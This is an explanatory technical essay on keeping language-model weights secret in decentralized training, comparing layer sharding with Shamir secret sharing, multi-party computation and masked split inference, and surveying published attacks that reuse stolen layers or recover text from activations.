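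Someone with 31 of the 32 layer shards lacks only 0.47 GB of weights, or 3.75 billion bits, while someone with 31 of 32 Shamir shares lacks the entire 15 GB. The missing 0.47 GB is far too much to guess, but a thief needs only replacement weights that work about as well as the originals. A company that wants to prevent free copies could accept the weaker protection of layer shards if replacing the missing layers were expensive enough, but splitting the model does not establish how expensive that would be.

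The table compares the methods for the 15 GB model and 32 holders, when recovery takes all 32 pieces. It ignores compression.

| Method | Size of each piece | What one holder learns | What 31 holders learn | Can a holder run layers with its piece alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's scheme | 15 GB | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Ramp scheme with a lower threshold of one | 0.48 GB | Nothing | 30/31 of the information | No |
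| Krawczyk's short shares | 0.47 GB and 32 bytes | Nothing it can feasibly compute | Nothing they can feasibly compute | No |
| Information dispersal with polynomials | 0.47 GB | 1/32 of the information, as combinations of weights | 31/32 of the information | No |
| Layer shards | 0.47 GB | Every weight in one stage, and possibly something about others | Every weight in 31 stages, and possibly something about the last | Yes |

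## What can the holder of a few layers learn or use?

In the example with 32 equal shards, each node holds 3.75 billion bits that a Shamir share would hide. That number does not measure how useful the bits would be to a thief. A single stage cannot write text, because it only turns one list of numbers into another. But its holder can study the weights, build a new model around them, or gather more stages and try to replace the missing ones. The holder also sees the activations and gradients that pass through the node.

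### Reading the weights

The first and last stages are the easiest to interpret. The first contains a table with one row of numbers for each token, and training tends to give similar rows to tokens that people use in similar ways, so its holder can list a token's nearest neighbours without running the model. The last contains a second table, which converts the final activations into a score for every possible next token. Someone with both tables can multiply them to get the predictions the model would make from each token if it skipped all its blocks. In a model with no blocks, this product could encode only which tokens tend to follow each token, and in a deep model it reflects those statistics less accurately.

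The output table also helps the holder interpret the blocks. As *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) explains, a transformer's final activations are the sum of the input token's row and what each block added. Multiplying one neuron's contribution by the output table therefore shows which tokens that neuron directly makes more likely. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that traced particular behaviours to specific parts of a model. Such studies usually run the model on text and inspect its weights, so the holder of a single stage could repeat only part of them.

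Outside contributors to Pluralis-8B had neither table, because Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself. They could read every weight in a middle stage, but those weights act on unlabeled numbers. A contributor who knew which passage was going through the node could have worked out some of the labels by comparing the text with the activations.

Weights can also show whether one model was derived from another. If a company suspects that a rival fine-tuned the company's model, or trained it a little further, comparing one matrix from each model may be enough to check. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, so the entry-by-entry correlation between two such matrices of unrelated random numbers is typically about 1/4,096, or 0.00024. A correlation of 0.01 would be too weak to see on a graph, but it would be about 41 times what chance normally produces. Fine-tuning usually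 changes weights so little that the correlation stays far above 0.01.

This calculation shows how much evidence one matrix can contain, but not how reliable an actual test would be, because real weights are not independent random numbers. A thief could also defeat an entry-by-entry comparison by reordering the neurons between two matrices, which would leave the model's output unchanged. Park's method for reassembling a shuffled network would still work, because it used the product of the two matrices, which reordering doesn't change. The owner of a sharded model might use such a test to recognise a stolen stage in a competitor's model, if the competitor's weights were available. A contributor might use one to find out whether a supposedly new model had started from a public one.

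### Building a new model from stolen layers

A thief with a few layers could use them as the starting weights of a smaller model. Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this in *When Attention Collapses* (2024) with GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. They trained a 12-layer version, then used layers 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12 to start three four-layer models. After the same amount of training, the first two predicted text better than a four-layer model started from random weights. The third did about as well as the random one. In the last four layers, attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to pick out relevant earlier words, had degenerated into nearly a plain average. Some shards may therefore be almost useless as starting weights.

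In a larger test, Sanyal and colleagues copied the first 24 layers of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, along with its token table and the part that makes predictions, and trained the result for 100,000 steps. It matched the loss (the error in predicting text) of the 48-layer original, which had also trained for 100,000 steps. A 24-layer model that started from random weights needed about twice as many steps to reach that loss. Since a step on 24 layers takes about half as much computing as a step on 48, the copied layers reduced the computing needed from roughly what the original took to roughly half of that.

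Even this may overstate the value of the stolen layers. Stacking, a method in which a growing network copies its own early layers, needs no stolen weights. It reached a loss of 2.65 in 100,000 steps, against 2.64 for the model with layers copied from a trained one. To match the loss of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium using its copied layers, the researchers trained models of 12, 14 and 16 layers in turn, each for 100,000 steps. The three rounds together took about 75% more computing than training the original.

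More recent work reports larger savings, but under conditions that few thieves would have. In *Where to Begin*, Krishnakumar, Sukthanker and colleagues (2025) initialized small models with parts of two Pythia models, which have 6.9 and 12 billion weights. To predict text as well as ordinary Pythia models of similar size, the small models needed 1.53 times fewer training tokens at about 410 million weights, 2.09 times fewer at 1 billion and 9.2 times fewer at 2.8 billion. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a larger one's predictions, raised the first two figures to 3.54 and 5.11.

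Krishnakumar and colleagues found good starting parts by trying many combinations from across the whole larger model and keeping the ones that predicted text best. Someone with only two or three stages could not run that search, and distillation needs the complete model's outputs. The savings are also relative to training a small model, so a thief who achieved them would still not have the equivalent of the large one.

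Stolen layers also do not work in just any network. Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation*, removed about every other layer from Qwen3-4B, an open model, and trained what remained on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the original's predictions and intermediate activations. When they put the original layers back a few at a time, performance rose smoothly towards the original's without further training. When the smaller model had instead started from random weights and gone through the same imitation training, adding original layers barely improved its performance.

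### Running a model with layers missing

A thief who holds most of the stages could run them and skip the missing ones. Each block only adds to the activations, so the activations pass through unchanged where a block is missing. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* reported in 2024 that, after a small amount of retraining, models could lose a substantial fraction of their deepest layers with little effect on question answering. Starting at the second-to-last layer and removing layers backwards from there worked nearly as well as choosing them by a more careful method.

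Later experiments found that the effect of removing a layer depends heavily on the layer and the task. Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers from several open models one at a time and measured the change in accuracy. Removing layer 16 from OLMo reduced its accuracy by an average of 66% over ten sets of test questions. Removing layer 14 reduced it by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems but only about 1% on a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 from Mistral improved its accuracy on the same mathematics problems by about 25%. When the layers to remove were chosen for the task, Llama-3-8B could lose 22% of its layers and keep an accuracy above 75% on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage.

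Picking an answer from a list is easier than writing one, and *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that pruned models' good results on multiple-choice tests do not consistently extend to GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several written steps to solve. Existing ways of repairing this damage often need large amounts of data and computing. *ShortOPD* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, on 192 prompts while removing more and more layers. The model wrote coherent but increasingly repetitive text with up to 12 layers missing, and gibberish beyond about 13.

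If Pluralis-8B behaved the same way, a thief could get readable text without two of its five middle stages, or a quarter of its 32 blocks. With three missing, the text would probably be unreadable. This estimate is optimistic for the thief, because researchers who prune models choose which layers to remove and leave both ends in place, whereas a thief has to work with whichever stages the network assigned. A group of outsiders with all five middle stages would have had 20 of the 32 blocks and no way to feed words in or get words out.

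### What the messages reveal

In a split model, activations can reveal the text that produced them. Politis and Pappas (2026) measured this with GPT-2 in *LLM-Attack Suite*. In their setup, a client keeps its text private, runs the first few layers and sends the activations to a server, which also returns gradients during training. The attacker never sees the text, but reads these messages and has a copy of the client's layers, either the public version from before the client's training or the exact trained version.

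For each position in a passage, the attacker uses the activations to pick 32 candidate tokens, runs them through its copy of the early layers, and keeps those that come closest to reproducing the observed activations. If the attacker also has the gradients, it uses them to choose half of the candidates. The researchers ran the attack on 256 passages of 32 tokens each, using ten separately trained models.

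| Split after layer | Attacker's copy of the early layers | Tokens recovered from activations | Tokens recovered with gradients added | Whole passages recovered from activations | Whole passages recovered with gradients added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public version | 97.39% | 98.29% | 43.13% | 55.51% |
| 3 | Trained version | 97.81% | 98.72% | 51.41% | 66.13% |
| 6 | Public version | 94.20% | 97.38% | 13.71% | 37.77% |
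| 6 | Trained version | 94.81% | 98.27% | 20.23% | 58.55% |

Using gradients increased the number of recovered tokens only slightly, but it increased the number of perfectly recovered passages much more, because a single wrong token keeps a passage from being perfect. To check that the gradients were responsible, Politis and Pappas repeated the attack at layer six with gradients from the wrong passages. Recovery fell to 93.91%, slightly worse than with no gradients.

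This leak exposes data, not weights. That matters little if the training text is public, as Long and colleagues say it can be, but it is serious if strangers' computers are processing somebody's medical questions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on a proof that two different texts never produce the same sequence of final-layer activations, so the activations carry exactly as much information as the text.

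Both attacks require the weights of the layers that produced the activations. A node in the middle of a model that strangers are training from scratch would first have to obtain the weights of the earlier layers. Compressing the activations also makes tokens harder to recover. When Politis and Pappas reduced each activation from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256, an attack designed for the compressed messages recovered an average of 19% to 69% of tokens, depending on where they had split the model. Their compression was at most twelvefold. Pluralis-8B compressed its activations a hundredfold by a different method, so an attack on it could recover a quite different share of tokens.

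Gradients also carry some information about the weights of later stages. In the small network from the first section, B sent A the gradients 4.5 and 2. Because all of B's weights were positive and its inputs were never negative, B's two layers amounted to multiplying the first activation by 4.5 and the second by 2, then adding the results. If A had known that the error was 1, it could have calculated any of B's outputs without knowing any of B's six weights, until B next changed them. In a real model, the gradients follow a much more complicated pattern and change with every passage, so an attacker would need a great many of them.

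### What the missing stages would cost

Long and colleagues measure protection by the excludability ratio, the computing needed to obtain an equivalent model by attack divided by the computing needed to train the original. In an appendix, they consider an attacker who has collected a large part of an unmorphed model, keeps those weights fixed and trains the rest. They call this ratio α but give no value for it. Their experiments instead test an attack on a complete set of stages that do not match.

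Fixing the stolen weights doesn't make training steps very cheap. For each token, training uses a weight in three operations of similar cost: computing the activations, passing gradients back to the previous layer, and finding the weight's own gradient. Fixed layers before the gap need only the first operation, and fixed layers after it need the first two. Suppose a thief lacks the fourth of Pluralis-8B's seven stages, which leaves 14 blocks before the gap, four in it and 14 after it. Training the missing stage would take as much work per token as fully training

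14 × 1/3 + 4 + 14 × 2/3 = 18 blocks,

or 56% of the work for all 32. A low α would therefore depend mainly on needing far fewer tokens. A thief with nodes in the third and fifth stages might do better, by recording what entered and left the missing stage for the same passages. It could then train a replacement for those four blocks alone, at 12.5% of the full work per token.

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker who had all but one of the 32 layers of Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, and could also query the complete model. The attacker replaced the missing layer with random weights and trained the resulting model to imitate 51,000 of the complete model's answers. When the last layer was missing, the copy reached on average 86.5% of the original's benchmark scores, and 96.9% with 500,000 answers.

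With the first layer missing, the same attack reached only 25.3%, or 25.8% with ten times as much data. An attacker with no layers scored 25.9%, mostly by guessing on multiple-choice questions. Results were similarly poor when any other single layer before about the fourteenth was missing. Huang and colleagues suggest that an error in an early layer disrupts every layer after it, and they prove a version of this for an idealised, infinitely deep transformer.

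Still, the attack was probably weak for many of those early layers. A layer of random weights disrupts the activations, whereas skipping the layer passes them on intact. The pruning experiments show that models often tolerate skipped layers well. The attack also used very little text by the standards of language-model training, so a poor result after 500,000 answers doesn't show how much computing a full repair would take.

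Blagoev and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of how much training it takes to make up for a missing stage, although they studied accidents, not theft. They divided their 500-million-weight model into six stages and, when a middle stage failed at random, replaced it with an average of its neighbours. Their training times imply that the model needed about 10,000 steps to reach its target loss with no failures, and about 14,500 when stages failed at a rate of 5% an hour. The second run represented 368 hours of training. If the rate applied to each of the four middle stages separately, there were about 74 failures, each adding about 60 steps, or 0.6% of the failure-free run. If it applied to the model as a whole, there were about 18 failures, each adding 2.4%.

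These percentages could be too low for a thief who wants to complete a finished model, because failures early in training destroyed less. A larger model, with 1.5 billion weights and a failure rate of 16%, still showed damage after 30,000 steps. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 17.59, compared with 16.07 without failures.

Long and colleagues consider a ratio above 0.1 very likely to be out of reach for individual attackers and coalitions. The experiment with half of GPT-2 XL implies a ratio of about 0.5, and the one with five of six stages implies a ratio nearer 0.01 or 0.02. Theft probably becomes feasible somewhere between those two cases, but the exact point would vary with the model and with which stages were missing. The first stage seems the most valuable to protect. Blagoev and colleagues' basic method could not replace it by averaging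 neighbours, and the attack on Llama2-7B failed without the first layer. Pluralis kept the first stage of its 8B model to itself, but that protection came from having a trusted operator, not from dividing the model among strangers.

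## Could a network be trained on true secret shares?

Yes, and researchers have done it with small networks, but the overhead would be prohibitive for a large language model. The technique is multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate on secret-shared data without revealing the data to one another. Each node would hold a share of every weight in the model, and each share would look like a random number.

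Training on secret shares gives up the main benefits of sharding. A Shamir share of Pluralis's 7.5-billion-weight model would take at least 15 GB, and in practice more, because the arithmetic needs room for intermediate results. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 61-bit numbers, which normally occupy eight bytes each, so a share of this model would take 60 GB. With ordinary Shamir shares, every node also does about as many multiplications as the whole model requires, so 32 nodes would together do about 32 times the work instead of dividing it.

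### Multiplying secret weights by public inputs

Layer 1 of the small network from the first section computes 2a − b, which is 5 when a = 3 and b = 1. Suppose three holders have Shamir shares of the weights 2 and −1, with a threshold of two. Modulo 17, −1 equals 16. The dealer hides the 2 in the line 2 + 5x and the 16 in the line 16 + 3x. Everyone knows the input, so each holder multiplies its share of the 2 by 3 and its share of the 16 by 1, then adds the results.

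| Holder | Share of 2 | Share of −1 | Result | Result modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 21 + 2 = 23 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 36 + 5 = 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 8 |

The results lie on the line 5 + x, so they are shares of the correct answer, 5. The holders sent no messages and learned nothing. This works because the secrets are the lines' constant terms, and multiplying a line by a public number or adding two lines does the same to those terms. Additive shares have the same property, as *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) explains.

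The activations that leave layer 1 depend on secret weights, so the holders have to keep them secret too. If they revealed the inputs and outputs of a layer's multiplications, anyone could recover the weights by solving linear equations. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 independent examples would be enough. From layer 2 onwards, the holders must therefore multiply secret activations by secret weights.

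### Multiplying two secrets

Layer 2 multiplies the activation 5 by a weight of −1. The holders have shares of the 5, and the dealer has hidden the −1 in a new line, 16 + 4x. Each holder multiplies its two shares together.

| Holder | Share of 5 | Share of −1 | Product modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 3 |

The products lie on (5 + x)(16 + 4x), which is 12 + 2x + 4x² modulo 17. Its value at 0 is 12, the same as −5 modulo 17, so the answer is correct. But the product is quadratic, so recovering the answer takes three holders instead of two. Multiplying two polynomials of degree d always gives one of degree 2d. If the holders multiplied this result by another shared weight, they would get a cubic, which takes four points to determine, and there are only three holders.

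Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson showed in 1988 that the holders can bring the degree back down by exchanging messages, and can therefore compute any function on shares. Their information-theoretic guarantee requires that fewer than half of the parties collude, or fewer than a third if the colluders may also break the protocol's rules.

Zhang and colleagues use a later method that needs fewer messages. Before the computation starts, the holders jointly create a random number that none of them knows, and share it twice, once with a curve and once with a line. Suppose the number is 9, its curve shares are 13, 6 and 5, and its line shares are 15, 4 and 10.

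1. Each holder adds its curve share to its product. The results are 14, 4 and 8 modulo 17, and holders 2 and 3 send theirs to holder 1.
2. Holder 1 recovers the masked answer: 3 × 14 − 3 × 4 + 8 = 38, or 4 modulo 17. The 4 reveals nothing, because the random number could have been anything.
3. Holder 1 sends the 4 to the others.
4. Each holder subtracts its line share from 4, which gives 6, 0 and 11. These lie on the line 12 + 11x, so any two holders can again recover the 12.

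A neuron with 4,096 inputs needs this exchange only once, because the holders can add up their 4,096 products before they reduce the degree.

Multiplying two shared values doubles the degree of the polynomial that hides them, which limits how many colluders a network can tolerate. With 32 nodes, the degree can be at most 15, because a product then has degree 30 and takes 31 points to determine. At that degree, any 16 nodes, possibly all run by one person, could recover the whole model.

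Two parties can multiply additive shares without an honest majority if they have help. A dealer gives them shares of two random numbers, u and v, and of the product uv. To multiply the secrets x and y, they reveal x − u and y − v, which look random, and use the identity

xy = (x − u)(y − v) + (x − u)v + (y − v)u + uv.

Every term on the right is either public or a public number times a shared one, so each party can finish alone. Each multiplication uses up a new set of random numbers, called a Beaver triple. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* identifies such aids as the primary communication bottleneck. Two parties can create the triples without a dealer, but then they need cryptography that is computationally secure.

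### Functions that are not polynomials

Holders can compute any polynomial by adding and multiplying, but a neural network also needs other functions. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To apply it, the holders have to compute whether a secret number is negative without learning the answer.

Modulo 17, the numbers 0 to 8 stand for themselves and 9 to 16 stand for −8 to −1. Doubling a number modulo 17 gives an even result if the number is zero or positive and an odd result if it is negative. For example, 5 becomes 10, while 12 (meaning −5) becomes 24, or 7 modulo 17. The holders can therefore find the sign from the last bit of the doubled number. To get that bit, they add a random mask whose bits they have shared separately, reveal the sum, and compare it with the mask bit by bit, using the shares, to correct for any wraparound. With 61-bit numbers, Zhang and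 colleagues' version takes 12 rounds of messages, compared with one for a whole matrix multiplication.

They also measured an older protocol with ordinary Shamir shares and 21 parties, over a simulated internet connection of 100 megabits per second. A layer with 50,176 outputs, each the sum of 800 products, took 0.87 seconds and 0.80 MB of traffic per party, not counting preparation. Applying ReLU to just 4,096 numbers took 12.62 seconds and 16.96 MB. Their own protocol reduced the ReLU step to 10.33 seconds and 7.75 MB by hiding four secrets in each polynomial. This makes it a ramp scheme, so fewer colluding parties are needed to learn something about the secrets.

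Language models need harder functions. Attention uses softmax, which takes exponentials and divides by their sum, and other steps need square roots. The parties have to approximate all of these with additions, multiplications and comparisons. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, explain that these functions take up most of the time under cryptography, whereas matrix multiplication does when a model runs normally.

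### Turning weights into whole numbers

The shares in these examples come from a finite set of whole numbers, while weights and activations have fractional parts. The standard solution is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies every number by a power of two and rounds the result to a whole number. Zhang and colleagues use 2¹³, or 8,192. A weight of 0.2 becomes 1,638, which represents about 0.19995.

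When the parties multiply two encoded numbers, the result contains the factor 8,192 twice, so they have to divide it by 8,192. They can do this while reducing the degree. Holder 1 divides the masked result before passing it on, and the others subtract a share of the mask that they had divided in advance. Rounding can make the answer too large by one unit (1/8,192), and there is a small chance of a much bigger error if the numbers are too large for the modulus.

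This loss of precision does little harm when a finished model runs. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) compared fixed-point with ordinary arithmetic in 13 combinations of model and task, and accuracy never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points. Training is more sensitive because it often changes weights by very small amounts, and with 13 binary places, any change smaller than about 0.00006 rounds to zero. More binary places would help, but they require a larger modulus or leave less room for large values.

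Sharing real numbers directly, without the encoding, removes the need for rescaling but also loses perfect secrecy, because nobody can draw a mask uniformly from the whole number line. Suppose a weight lies between 0 and 1, and its mask lies between −1,000 and 1,000. Most masked values reveal nothing about the weight, but a masked value of 1,000.4 shows that the weight is at least 0.4. Such a value turns up less than once in 2,000 times. But if the parties mask the same weight 60,000 times, with a fresh mask each time, the largest masked value will typically be within about 0.03 of its upper limit, which is 1,000 plus the weight. An attacker can then subtract 1,000 to estimate the weight to that accuracy. Masks modulo 17 avoid this because the result wraps around.

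A wider mask leaks more slowly but makes the calculation less accurate. Near one million, the values that the common 32-bit format for real numbers can represent are 0.0625 apart, so adding a weight of 0.02 to a mask of that size would leave the mask's value unchanged. Designers who use real-valued masks therefore have to balance secrecy against accuracy. *SpliTEE* (2026) chooses the scale of its noise and relies on differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on the leak but does not eliminate it.

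### The cost of running a language model

Most recent work concerns inference, which means running a finished model. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 cryptographic systems for inference. The largest model that any of them fully protected grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and has not grown since. The table gives their figures for producing one token with three of these systems, and their projections for larger models. An unprotected model with 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token.

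| System | Parties | 7 to 13 billion weights | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | Three | 164 seconds, 2.1 GB | 27 minutes, 21 GB | 2.6 hours, 119 GB |
| SIGMA (2024) | Two and a dealer | 23–38 seconds, 12–19 GB, and 255–419 GB of keys | 115 seconds, 58 GB, and 1.4 TB of keys | 384 seconds, 188 GB, and 4.9 TB of keys |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Two | 832 seconds, 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours, 18 GB | 13 hours, 43 GB |

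SIGMA is the fastest because a dealer does much of the work in advance, and its reported times exclude that work. The dealer supplies keys containing random numbers and instructions for evaluating the harder functions, and the parties need new keys for every query. Delivering 1.4 TB of keys over a fast local network would take about 20 minutes.

These figures are only a rough guide. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, not fourteen. Systems differ in hardware, networks and what their reported figures include, and Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 pairs had directly comparable results.

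The fastest recent result for a model of this size comes from Ma and colleagues, who improved how SIGMA handles non-polynomial functions. Their system processed 64 tokens with Meta's LLaMA-7B in 8.9 seconds, using one graphics processor per party and 134 GB of keys. SIGMA took 10.9 seconds on the same machines. But Ma and colleagues designed their system to hide users' text, and they treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise. Hiding the weights too would take more resources, because the parties could no longer do the matrix multiplications on their own.

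All these systems use only two or three parties on fast connections. Zhang and colleagues ran a test closer to a network of volunteers, with 63 parties on the simulated internet connection and protection against up to 20 colluders. Classifying one small picture with VGG16, an image-recognition network from 2014, took 38 minutes and 695 MB of traffic per party.

The guarantees are also weaker than the one Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson proved. Ma and colleagues prove a computational guarantee, meaning that an attacker with limited computing power cannot distinguish what a party sees from simulated data. BumbleBee depends on encryption. Even Zhang and colleagues, who use Shamir shares, assume attackers with limited computing power and expand short seeds to produce some of their random numbers. They also assume a private channel between every two parties, which on the internet is normally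 an encrypted connection. An attacker with unlimited computing power could record the traffic, decrypt it and collect enough shares to recover the weights. To prevent this, every pair of nodes would have to exchange in advance as much truly random data as they planned to send.

Most of the systems, 55 of 62 by Das and colleagues' count, also assume that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees. Anonymous volunteers might send false values instead. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) models a system in which a dealer protects against such cheating, and finds that the dealer would have to send 21.8 to 563 GB per query.

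### The cost of training

Training adds two slow stages to each step. After computing the output on shares, the parties have to compute every gradient on shares and then adjust every weight. In the small network, the gradient for the weight 0.2 was 2 × 5. Both numbers depend on secret weights, so this is another multiplication of two secrets. The parties could subtract a fixed multiple of the gradient from the weight without communicating, but optimizers such as AdamW, which Pluralis used, also divide by a square root for every weight.

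*SecP-Tuning* (2025) measured the time and network traffic needed to train RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 layers and about 355 million weights. Two parties held shares of all the weights and trained them on passages of 512 tokens. One training step took about ten minutes and 970 GB of traffic on a local network running at 3 gigabits per second. One of these figures is probably wrong, because such a network would need at least 22 minutes to carry 970 GB, even with half going in each direction. Computing the gradients and adjusting the weights took 73% of the step's time.

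Ten minutes per step is too slow to train a large model. If each step covered 32 passages, the 500 billion tokens used for Pluralis-8B would take about 30 million steps, or 580 years. Pluralis-8B, with 8.6 billion weights, is also about 24 times as large as RoBERTa-large, so each step would require more computing. Many groups of machines working in parallel could finish sooner, but the total computing required would not fall.

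*SecP-Tuning* proposes a method that is about 12 times faster and needs about one seventeenth of the traffic because it leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts only a prompt, a short list of numbers placed before the model's input. This method can adapt a trained model to a new task, but it cannot train one from scratch.

Other measurements cover smaller networks or smaller changes:

- *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) trained a small network for analysing blood cells on shares held by three parties. Twenty passes through the data took about 20 minutes at 5 gigabits per second and 45 minutes at 1 gigabit. In a related task, the results were nearly as accurate as those of ordinary training.
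- *PriFFT* (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on 67,300 short texts in 40 to 85 minutes, with one client and one server. It reports 35 minutes for the larger BERT-large, which suggests either different hardware or that most of the model did not take part in the protected training.
- *Felid* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a single computer calculate on encrypted data, in place of secret shares. It reduced the time to fine-tune a two-layer model on one batch of text from 5,238 seconds to 651. The encrypted training adjusted only small matrices added to the model.

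The blood-cell network shows that training on true secret shares is mathematically possible but slow. Its training time more than doubled when the network connection was five times slower, so a slow home connection would be a serious problem even for a model of that size.

### SLIP-SEC: a split with one trusted party

A more efficient approach is to let one party be trusted. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a way for a company to run its model mostly on a customer's device without giving the customer the whole model. The company's server is the trusted party, and the device is untrusted.

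The company writes each weight matrix W as a sum, W = W_C + W_D. The server keeps W_C, and the device receives W_D in the clear. Since (W_C + W_D)a = W_C a + W_D a, each side can multiply its own part by the activations a, and the server can add the results. But if the server sent the activations unmasked, the device would see what entered each layer and could often work out what came out. It could then solve for the weights as described earlier. The protocol therefore masks the activations:

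1. Before anybody uses the model, the server draws a random mask r modulo a large prime and computes W_D r.
2. For each layer after the first, the server sends the device a + r instead of a.
3. The device multiplies this by its part and returns W_D(a + r).
4. The server subtracts W_D r, which leaves W_D a, and adds W_C a.
5. The server applies ReLU or whatever function comes next, and moves on to the next layer.

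In the small network, layer 2 receives the activations 4 and 5 and computes a − b. Suppose the server splits its weights, 1 and −1, into 3 and −2 for itself and −2 and 1 for the device. It draws the random masks 10 and 8, adds them to the activations, and sends the device 14 and 13. The device computes −2 × 14 + 13 = −15, or 2 modulo 17. The server had calculated in advance that the masks would contribute −2 × 10 + 8 = −12, or 5 modulo 17. It subtracts this from the device's result to get −3. With its own weights, the server computes 3 × 4 − 2 × 5 = 2. The total is −1, which equals 4 − 5, and ReLU turns it into 0.

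The device would have been just as likely to receive 14 and 13 if the activations had been any other pair of numbers. Jain and colleagues prove this for the whole protocol by replacing every message with random numbers. The device sees exactly the same distribution of values either way, so it learns nothing from the messages beyond its own part of the model, the input and the model's answer. The proof makes no cryptographic assumptions, and they call the protocol information-theoretically secure against a device that follows the rules. They also add a check for false results. With 32 layers and a 61-bit prime, even the simplest form of the check would miss a false result at most about once in 72 quadrillion times.

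This proof covers the messages but not W_D, which the device can read freely. To protect the model, Jain and colleagues assume that the split is "safe". They define a split as safe if, for any approximate copy of the model that an attacker can build using W_D and queries to the complete model, someone could build one about as good from the queries and answers alone. The definition considers only attackers whose running time is polynomial, which means it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of weights. The guarantee for the model as a whole is therefore computational at best.

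Jain and colleagues do not prove that any split is safe. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. The server keeps the few largest patterns as W_C, and the device gets the rest as W_D. They call this a heuristic and refer to experiments in a companion paper. In the terms used for layer shards, W_D has a great deal of mutual information with the model, and the only evidence that this information is useless is that attacks have failed.

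Another weakness of the definition is that it distinguishes polynomial from slower attacks without measuring how much computing either takes. Jain and colleagues mention a polynomial-time attack that recovers certain kinds of network from their answers. For those networks, a split would be safe under the definition even if W_D were the entire model, because an attacker without W_D could eventually obtain a copy too. A company cares whether theft takes an hour or a year, and both can be polynomial. In a footnote, Jain and colleagues mention a more practical standard, under which an attack is efficient if it takes significantly less computing than retraining the model. This standard is close to the condition in Long's 2024 essay.

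### The cost of a full random mask

The server could avoid the question of safety by drawing a completely random matrix R, keeping it, and giving the device W + R modulo the prime. The device would then hold a true additive share of the weights, equally consistent with every possible model. To get the correct result, the server would have to subtract R times the activations. Multiplying by R takes as much work as multiplying by W, because R is just as large and has no pattern that would allow shortcuts. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each takes about 16.8 million multiplications per token, so the server would save no work by using the device.

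Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, describe the same problem on a single device, where a small protected area of the processor is the trusted party and the graphics processor is the untrusted one. They call a full random mask secure but self-defeating. People who use multi-party computation accept the extra work of having the party that holds R and the party that holds W + R each do a full-sized multiplication.

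SLIP-SEC has the same problem. For each mask, the server must compute W_D r, which takes as much work as multiplying a full matrix by the activations. It cannot reuse masks, for the same reason that Shamir's dealer cannot reuse coefficients. Jain and colleagues call a protocol efficient if the trusted party does no more than, for example, a tenth of the work of running the model alone. Their protocol can meet that standard only if the preparation is not counted. A server can still prepare masks at night to answer faster during the day. Training would lose even this advantage, because every step changes the weights and makes the stored products out of date.

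The server can save work by using a mask with a simple structure. A low-rank mask is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. If the narrow side is 8 and the full matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, removing the mask takes 65,536 multiplications per token, 1/256 as many as for a full-sized random mask. But the mask contains only 65,536 random numbers, which by Shannon's limit is far too few to hide 16.8 million weights perfectly. Zhou and colleagues recovered good copies of models from several published schemes that combine masks with simple structures. Expanding a short random seed into a full-sized mask would save storage, but the guarantee would be computational rather than perfect, and the server would still have to do all 16.8 million multiplications.

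## Why can no usable model be secret from an attacker with unlimited computing?

True secret shares can hide a model's weights from an attacker with unlimited computing. But the attacker only needs a model that works as well as the original, and can get one without copying the weights, either by training it again or by reconstructing it from the original's answers. A node that runs some of the layers can also keep them. Each method has its own conditions, so preventing one does not prevent the others.

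### Training the model again

If the code and the training data are public, anyone with enough computing can repeat the training. Long and colleagues' design allows both to be public, and they count retraining as an attack that takes exactly as much computing as the original run.

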